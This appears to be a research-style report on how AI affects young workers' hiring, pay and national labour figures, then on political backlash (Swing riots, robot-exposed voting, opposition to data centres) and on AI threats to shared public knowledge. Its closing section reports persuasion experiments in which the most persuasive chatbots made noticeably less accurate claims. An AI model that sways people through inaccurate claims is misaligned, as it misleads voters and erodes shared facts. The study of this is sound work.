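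The two studies also measure different things. Someone who wanted to work in marketing but took a warehouse job is not counted in an exposed occupation in payroll data, but is not unemployed. Young people who return to university drop out of both sets of figures. Both findings can therefore be right if AI has changed which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. Young people would still lose out, but less than if they had no job.

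Other survey evidence also points to stability. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis published on 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had changed, but not in a way that clearly followed the arrival of AI. The lab's 2025 study, which its researchers described for Brookings, had found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI were very steady, and that the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising.

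The Yale method is well suited to finding a large upheaval that changes what the whole workforce does, but it would easily miss a shift among 22-year-olds. Looking at unemployed people's former occupations also misses those who have never had a job.

The way a study measures exposure to AI affects its findings less than the people and outcomes it looks at. Some measures rely on a model's or an expert's judgement of what AI could do, and others on what people ask it to do. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, from the Economic Innovation Group, compared several measures in 2025 and found at most a slight relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers on any of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a clear fall in young people's employment on all five alternative measures they tried.

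The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, whose jobs are on average much less exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. The rise in both groups shows that there is a broader cause, but AI could still have made a general slowdown worse for graduates.

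### Longer searches for work

Studies by the regional Federal Reserve banks in Cleveland and Richmond trace the recent rise in unemployment mainly to slow job finding.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

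In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed found that job-finding rates fell most among people with stable work histories, who would normally find another job quickly. Rates also fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI. But in a companion study, they calculate that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. AI cannot easily explain that half, at least not directly.

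The Dallas Fed found that fewer young people work in occupations exposed to AI mainly because fewer go straight from outside the workforce, for example from university, into a job. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed mattered less. Because employment had fallen with exposure only among younger workers, the Dallas Fed concluded that AI had so far only slightly affected the national unemployment rate.

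In later work at the same bank, Smith (2026) more firmly attributes labour-market weakness to AI. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

Some evidence points to layoffs as well. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. Claims are a good source because they are complete administrative records, but they mostly miss people looking for a first job, who have not earned enough to qualify for benefits. California also has an unusually large technology industry, so its layoffs may not resemble those elsewhere.

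The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. But in most groups, people who have searched for at least six months make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be among them, though that advantage is shrinking.

### The missing white-collar jobs

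Researchers can also look for jobs that firms never created by comparing employment with its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports such an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. If white-collar employment had continued to grow as it did between 2005 and 2019, America would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

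The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment and its 2005 to 2019 trend, not the number of people AI has replaced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Much of the shortfall is growth that did not happen. The trend period includes a deep recession and a long recovery, and a different starting year would give a different total. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

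The figures for job advertisements are closer to a test of AI's effect, because they compare industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its average for 2021–26. The share hardly changed across the whole economy. This agrees with the Stanford result, though the effect is much smaller.

France shows a similar pattern under very different employment laws. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. Terminations have fallen too. Total employment has not grown noticeably faster or slower at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms. The French results make purely American explanations, such as the Federal Reserve's rate increases,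 less convincing. But Europe also had a pandemic, rising interest rates and more remote work. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, which would hide some job losses.

Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI, though not about young people's prospects. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already* (2026) makes a similar point about the United States, where seasonal hiring of teenagers slowed even in the sectors that AI affects least. When hiring falls everywhere, only the extra fall in exposed jobs can count as evidence that AI is reducing it.

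### Pay

AI could also lower workers' pay without eliminating their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this among young workers. Starting salaries for young recruits did not depend on how exposed their jobs were to AI, and among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew only slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The data cover base salaries but not bonuses or company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work such as software development.

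In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on AI use. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent for top earners. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

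If this is right, counting jobs misses most of the damage. But the pattern across workers is a reason for doubt. Low-paid workers received unusually large rises just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, so a slowdown after 2023, as the shortage eased, would be expected even without AI. An explanation based on AI would also have to account for why pay suffered most in service jobs and not among the well-paid office workers whose tasks AI is usually thought to threaten.

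### The national totals

Unemployment in the United States has not been high. The rate was 4.2% in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026) and 4.0% in November. Job growth has been erratic. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October (PBS News, *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns*, 2026), but payrolls fell by 6,000 in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). A single month's figure is a poor guide because the government often revises it. For example, it raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000 jobs.

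Companies have blamed AI for few layoffs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has destroyed.

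The layoff count could be too high or too low. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, and Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen making this accusation. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also cannot include people whom companies never hired.

Productivity data do not suggest that machines are replacing workers on a large scale either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is healthy growth, but at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already doing a large share of US work much more cheaply than people, productivity should be growing faster.

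Workers' share of income looks worse. In the third quarter, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year when that share is below half since records began in 1929.

So-so automation would produce ordinary productivity growth and a falling labour share of income. The same pattern would appear if profits rose for other reasons, such as weaker competition or a boom in spending on chips. Labour's share was falling long before generative AI, so a record low in 2026 partly continues that trend. These figures are consistent with Acemoglu's warning about AI, but they are very weak evidence for it.

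### How slow hiring hides displacement

A firm can cut a large share of its junior jobs without dismissing anyone, so the loss doesn't appear in layoff statistics. Suppose an office employs 100 juniors, and each year a fifth of them leave for promotions or other jobs. The office normally hires 20 people to replace them. If it starts using AI and hires only ten a year, it will have 90 juniors after one year, 82 after two and about 76 after three.

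The people who would have filled those jobs are hard to find in other statistics too. Some take a different job, stay at university or stop looking, and only those actively searching count as unemployed. Workers who already have jobs tend to resign less often when openings are scarce, so total employment looks steady.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are also a small part of the labour force, making up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Adjusting for education would roughly halve that. Ordinary fluctuations in a national labour market could hide an effect of this size, especially while the rest of the market is growing.

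Hidden displacement is only one possible explanation for the figures. The firm in the office example would show the same pattern if it had cut hiring because of high interest rates. Slow hiring therefore does not prove that AI is to blame, even though a low layoff count does not rule out harm from AI. The case for displacement depends on comparing jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that are not, and that comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are otherwise similar.

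### Disruption without AGI, and signs of something worse

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some white-collar occupations, but by less than the 19% gap suggests. The end of the pandemic boom alone does not easily explain the link with automating uses of AI, the French results or the continued widening of the gap. However, the education adjustment and the weaker results in national surveys are good reasons to think that causes other than AI account for a substantial part of the gap.

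If AI has had this effect, systems well short of AGI caused it. The gap opened when language models still made frequent mistakes and few firms had built their work around them. That supports the view that AI can cause disruption before AGI exists. It gives almost no support to the stronger claim that AI could destabilise society, because the losses so far fall on a small group in an economy with 4% unemployment.

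Labour-market data also lag behind the technology. Payroll figures for June 2026 mostly reflect hiring decisions made when firms were using earlier models, and many firms are still adopting AI. Two-thirds of the Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). Figures that show little disruption today are therefore poor evidence of how the models of late 2026 will affect jobs once firms have widely adopted them.

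In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, defined as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. But Berger expects fast and painful changes in particular occupations, with lower wages for many of the people affected.

American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. More than 30 states had to borrow from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits, but the payments continued. For the benefit system, even that crisis was mostly a disruption on the severity scale. The indicators most worth watching therefore cover both workers and the institutions that support them.

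| Reading | Position in 2026 | Sign that disruption is spreading | Sign of destabilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Weak for young people in exposed jobs | Experienced workers in exposed jobs fall behind too | None from hiring alone |
| Job losses | No general rise in exposed jobs | Layoffs rise in exposed jobs outside a recession | Claims arrive faster than benefit offices can process them |
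| Unemployment | 4.0% in November | It climbs for several years while output grows | Unemployment funds run out and nobody will lend to them |
| Income from work | 49.6% of domestic income | Total pay falls while profits rise | Taxes on pay no longer cover pensions, and the government cannot borrow the difference |

The last row depends more on total pay, which payroll taxes draw on, than on labour's share. If national income grew by 5% in a year while labour's share fell from 50% to 49%, total pay would still rise by about 2.9%. If income grew by only 1%, the same fall in share would cut total pay by about 1%. A falling share is therefore much more dangerous to public finances when automation adds little to growth.

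## When does economic loss, or the fear of it, become political instability?

Economic loss is politically dangerous only under certain conditions. Most people who lose a job never riot, and most democracies have survived much higher unemployment than the United States had in 2026. But people can act on losses they merely expect, so AI could change how they vote, study and invest before they lose anything.

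### From lost work to unrest

Job losses matter more politically when they are concentrated. A loss of 1% of a country's jobs, spread evenly, goes unnoticed in most towns. But when one valley loses a third of its jobs, the shops close too, and people who want to leave can't sell their homes. Neighbours with the same grievance can also organise more easily than strangers scattered across a country.

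Governments could prevent much of the anger by replacing lost income, but they often replace little of it. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that when competition from Chinese imports hit American factory towns, extra benefit payments replaced only about a tenth of the income that households lost. Cutting benefits can add to the anger. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer found that support for UKIP, which campaigned to take Britain out of the European Union, rose by several percentage points more in the districts that lost most from welfare cuts after 2010.

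People who lose work, or fear losing it, may also blame the wrong cause. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found that American workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and favour limits on immigration. Few politicians campaign against factory robots, but AI may attract more of the blame because its chief executives are famous and its data centres are enormous.

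Angry people will probably vote if they expect an election to help. They have more reason to turn to threats or destruction if they have no vote or think officials ignore them. The same economic loss could therefore lead to a change of government in one country and arson in another.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that a machine can cause violence comes from rural England in 1830. Labourers had always threshed by hand in winter, separating grain from chaff, and this work supplied up to half of their income in that season. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across the country.

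*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but soil had not predicted unrest in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots.

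The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots. With some 600 recorded machines, that would make 3,900 riots, more than took place. The records probably missed most machines, so each one on record stands for several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one.

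Other work nearby seems to have reduced the violence. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more remote half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to these smaller groups.

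Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread. A national average can therefore look tolerable while some families lose half their winter income.

The machines were one cause among several. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, and the other fuel included a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

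Threshing machines did only one task and still provoked riots, so a technology does not need general intelligence to cause serious unrest. But the riots did not destabilise the British state. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19.

### Robots, imports and votes

Modern studies mostly find effects on voting rather than violence. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from that of local economic trouble, it predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. It estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These effects are small nationally,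 but the robots were concentrated in places that made cars and other heavy goods.

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election was higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after they allowed for trade and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president.

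Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi studied a different shock, competition from Chinese imports, in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). Places facing more of this competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Moderate Democrats lost ground in almost all of these places, replaced by conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and by liberal Democrats where minorities formed the majority.

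The same economists separately calculated that slower growth in Chinese imports would also have given Clinton those three states and the presidency. Both calculations can be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Many other small shifts in votes could also have changed the result, so neither calculation shows that machines or imports were the main reason Trump won.

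European voters reacted in a similar way. In a 2021 paper covering 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig measured people's exposure to automation by the jobs they would probably have held before robots spread. They didn't use current jobs because someone who lost factory work to a robot might now be a shop assistant. People whose likely jobs were easier to automate supported the radical right more, even after the researchers accounted for views on immigration and cultural change.

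All of these studies compare more exposed people or places with less exposed ones. Such comparisons are good at detecting an effect, but they can't tell us much about its total size in a country, because a new party or a harsher style of campaigning reaches both exposed and unexposed voters.

Voting for a radical party is not destabilisation either. Elections exist partly to let angry people remove a government peacefully, and most democracies withstood these shocks. A government that wins on such votes might later weaken the courts or refuse to accept defeat, but these studies did not follow events that far. None of them, for example, examined the causes of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

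The robot shock was also gradual, and the import shock hit mainly manufacturing. If AI removed office work across many regions within a few years, the loss would be outside the range of this evidence. It might provoke a much stronger reaction, but governments might also give much more generous help, as they did during the pandemic, when they paid the wages of millions of people who couldn't work.

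### Acting on a forecast

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that failed because of a rumour that it would. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The depositors were wrong about the bank's condition, but once others had started withdrawing their money, it was sensible for each of them to do the same.

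Predictions about AI can also be self-fulfilling, though some make themselves less likely to come true. American students' choice of degree may be an example. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges in autumn 2026, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6%, and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so students were choosing other subjects rather than giving up on college.

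The decline had begun by autumn 2025, when enrolment in these programmes fell by between 3.6% and 14.0%, depending on the type of institution, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. MarketWatch (2026) also reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year but only 34 in the year below.

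Fear of AI is a likely cause of the decline, but not the only one. The Clearinghouse's enrolment figures don't include students' reasons. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) notes that hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed, so students are reacting partly to current job conditions. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the wider changes in enrolment to limits on federal graduate loans, the cost of study, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Some students have moved to related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were growing quickly.

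A student who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030 and had to guess what AI would do by then when choosing a subject. If students avoid programming and their fears prove exaggerated, there will be too few new programmers and their pay will rise. The economist Richard Freeman found this kind of cycle among American engineers in the 1970s, when high salaries attracted too many students and the resulting surplus discouraged the next group. If AI does take over programming, the students who chose other subjects will have avoided a bad investment. Either way, university departments that expanded during the boom will suffer most of the damage.

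### A market fall and a work of fiction

Share prices react to forecasts much faster than students do. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a memo written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it, AI has displaced so many white-collar workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 has fallen by 38% and the economy is stuck in a deflationary spiral.

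American shares fell sharply the next day. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason, but noted that Citrini had clearly presented it as a scenario, not a prediction. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also blamed the essay for falls in the shares of big technology and financial companies.

Others attributed less of the fall to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", but noted that fears about AI had set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Guilfoyle's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* (2026) also looked for causes beyond the essay. The essay probably frightened investors who were already nervous, but its share of that Monday's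 fall is unknown because there is no way to know how the market would have moved without it.

The episode was also much less dangerous than a bank run. A run can destroy a sound bank because the bank owes its depositors cash on demand, but a software company whose share price falls 10% still has the same customers and revenue. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, and investors who agreed with it could buy the shares at the lower price.

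A lasting fall in share prices could harm the economy, because households that feel poorer spend less and companies find it harder to raise money. Fortune (2026) reports warnings that panics set off by unverified stories online could slow growth worldwide. Part of Citrini's story would then have come true, but jobs would have disappeared because people feared AI, not because AI could do the work.

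### If AI investment disappoints

Companies that borrow to build data centres are more like Merton's bank. They must repay lenders on schedule, whether or not customers have appeared, and many need new loans to finish building. If lenders lose confidence, a project that would eventually have made money can fail.

The sums are large enough to affect whole economies. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half the money to come from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a fall in share prices as severe as the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and cut consumer spending growth by 3.5 percentage points.

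How much a crash damages politics probably depends on who bears the losses. The dot-com crash of 2000–02 wiped out more than three-quarters of the value of the Nasdaq, an index with many technology shares, but shareholders bore most of the loss and unemployment peaked at 6.3%. In the 2008 crash, the losses were on mortgages that banks had financed with borrowed money, and unemployment reached 10%. AI companies paid for the early part of the current boom largely from their own profits, so it resembled the dot-com boom, but more debt makes it more like 2008.

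Financial crises seem to affect elections more than ordinary recessions do. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 for *Going to Extremes* (2016). After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would rise to about 13%. The researchers found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions.

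An investment crash is unusual among the dangers of AI because it becomes more likely if AI earns less than expected. It could happen even if the technology works. Railways transformed Victorian Britain and still ruined many of the people who bought railway shares in 1845. AI could keep solving famous mathematical problems while competition pushed prices too low for the companies building data centres to recover their costs.

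### Opposition to data centres

The largest public backlash in 2026 was against AI data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched the whole of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months, according to Fortune (2026).

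The pace then slowed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures as 45 projects worth $68 billion. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that another research firm, Relae, counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

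In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They approved 40 of them, according to Arria's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). These results exaggerate national opposition, since such measures usually reach the ballot only where opposition is already strong. But TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* suggests that the opposition is a majority view well beyond those towns.

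Data centres also featured in larger contests. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all promised to be tough on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is harder to tell how many votes this won them. An analysis of rural counties, linked in McLaren's article, found that local data centres had mixed effects on voting.

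Most of the complaints about data centres do not concern machines taking jobs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI. In Texas, candidates attacked a sales-tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso said rural voters had noticed "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres.

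These complaints hardly depend on how capable the AI is. A data centre running mediocre chatbots would use as much electricity as one running a near-AGI system. AI companies can therefore provoke a national political conflict before AGI exists, simply by building data centres very quickly.

Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that 52% of Americans worry about AI itself. But worry is a weak predictor of unrest, because people worry about many things without acting on them.

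### Threats and violence

A few people have resorted to violence. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The allegations were still unproven in court when the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* discussed the cases. It cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

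The suspected motives were very different, and neither attack looks like revenge by a displaced worker. The Indianapolis note was about a local building. Investigators found writings by the San Francisco suspect warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, a fear about systems that don't exist yet.

Tension has also grown in local disputes over data centers. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Threats like these could affect institutions more than a single attack would if they led councillors to resign or to vote out of fear.

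SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Wired, in which American security officials warn that widespread use of AI could contribute to social unrest and violence against technology companies. These warnings are about what might happen, and they come from agencies that tend to find threats because their job is to look for them. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, notes that many organisations critical of AI have publicly rejected violence.

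Anger about wider problems can quickly lead to attacks on computer infrastructure, as it did in Nepal. In September 2025, crowds protesting against corruption, a lack of jobs and a ban on social media set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu, disrupting internet access across the country. The prime minister resigned. The building was not an AI data centre, but The Soufan Center (2025) argues that data centres could become symbolic targets if people come to believe that AI is making unemployment and inequality worse, and that this belief may matter more than AI's actual effect on jobs.

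### Reactions to harm and reactions to fear

Some of these reactions followed losses that people had already suffered, and others anticipated losses that might never come.

| Reaction | Felt or feared? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Swing riots, 1830 | Mostly felt | Machines had already taken labourers' winter work |
| Votes in places exposed to robots or imports | Mostly felt | Jobs and wages had already fallen there |
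| Fewer computer science students, 2025–26 | Both | Junior hiring has slowed, but new students will graduate years from now |
| Fall in share prices, February 2026 | Feared | The essay described an imaginary 2028 |
| Opposition to data centres, 2026 | Both | Some residents already blame them for higher bills, but many disputes concern unbuilt sites |
| Alleged attack on Altman's home, 2026 | Feared | The suspect's writings warned of human extinction |

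A government can compensate workers for wages they have lost, but not for losses they only fear, and reassurance from officials who have been wrong before may not help. Fear can also spread much faster than job losses, because a frightening essay can reach millions in a weekend. It can fade just as quickly if nothing happens, whereas a town that has lost its main employer can stay poor.

AI companies themselves contribute to the fear. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the view that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. People who believe that a harmful change is coming and that voting cannot affect it have lost their main reason to wait for a peaceful remedy.

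### When backlash leads to reform

Backlash can also make a country more stable. The Swing riots helped to bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many more men and removed some of the worst abuses in parliamentary elections. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. On this view, the violence frightened Britain's rulers into sharing some of their power, which may have spared the country the revolutions that occurred elsewhere in Europe.

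The rioters gained little. The Act mostly enfranchised middle-class men, and farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Parliament also made poor relief harsher in 1834. Reform can therefore stabilise a state without helping the people whose losses caused the unrest.

American opponents of data centres have much better options than the labourers of 1830 had. They can vote, petition and speak at council meetings, and in 2026 they often won. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments that have paused new projects before any developer has applied, to give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity. These pauses cost developers money, but a working political system should respond to grievances in this way.

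A successful backlash can also harm everyone else. In *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of their paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where labourers had rioted. This result deserves less weight than the findings on the riots themselves, because the abstract of the published version omits it. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE), the researchers suggest that governments consider stronger welfare systems and more alternative jobs instead of slowing new technology.

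Governments may not choose so carefully under pressure. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that mass displacement of office workers could create a "Luddite political environment" in which sound policy is nearly impossible and proposals range from crackdowns on AI to welfare promises the state can't afford. Leicht is writing about human-level AI, but the office workers most exposed to today's systems are already better educated and better connected than the labourers of 1830. They could win help much sooner, but also protection for their own professions at the expense of people with less influence.

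## Can AI-made content and persuasion break shared public knowledge?

Votes, petitions and council meetings can settle a grievance only if people agree on some basic facts, such as who won an election, what a candidate said and how many residents really object to a new building. People can disagree bitterly about policy and still share those facts. That agreement could break down if falsehoods became very convincing, or if people stopped trusting any evidence they hadn't seen in person. This would count as destabilisation on the severity scale if, for example, so many voters rejected the evidence about a count that no court could settle who had won.

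AI could damage shared public knowledge in four ways. None requires AGI, because today's general-purpose models can already do the work each involves.

| Mechanism | What AI makes cheap | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| False content at scale | Realistic images, voices, videos and articles | People who see the content and believe it |
| Persuasion in conversation | A patient, well-informed debater for every voter | People willing to discuss politics with a chatbot |
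| Coordinated fake personas | Thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people | Platforms and editors that fail to notice |
| Flooding of institutions | Letters, complaints and papers that look like hard work | An office that has to read whatever arrives |

### Chatbots that change minds

The most worrying evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots try to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model for about nine minutes. On average, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written.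 A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared was how AI would persuade, added less than half a point. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

Later training also mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. In another test, a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A group with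 little money might therefore be able to build a persuasive model, although the model choosing the replies in this test was a version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The most persuasive one, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but 62% when told to rely on information. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

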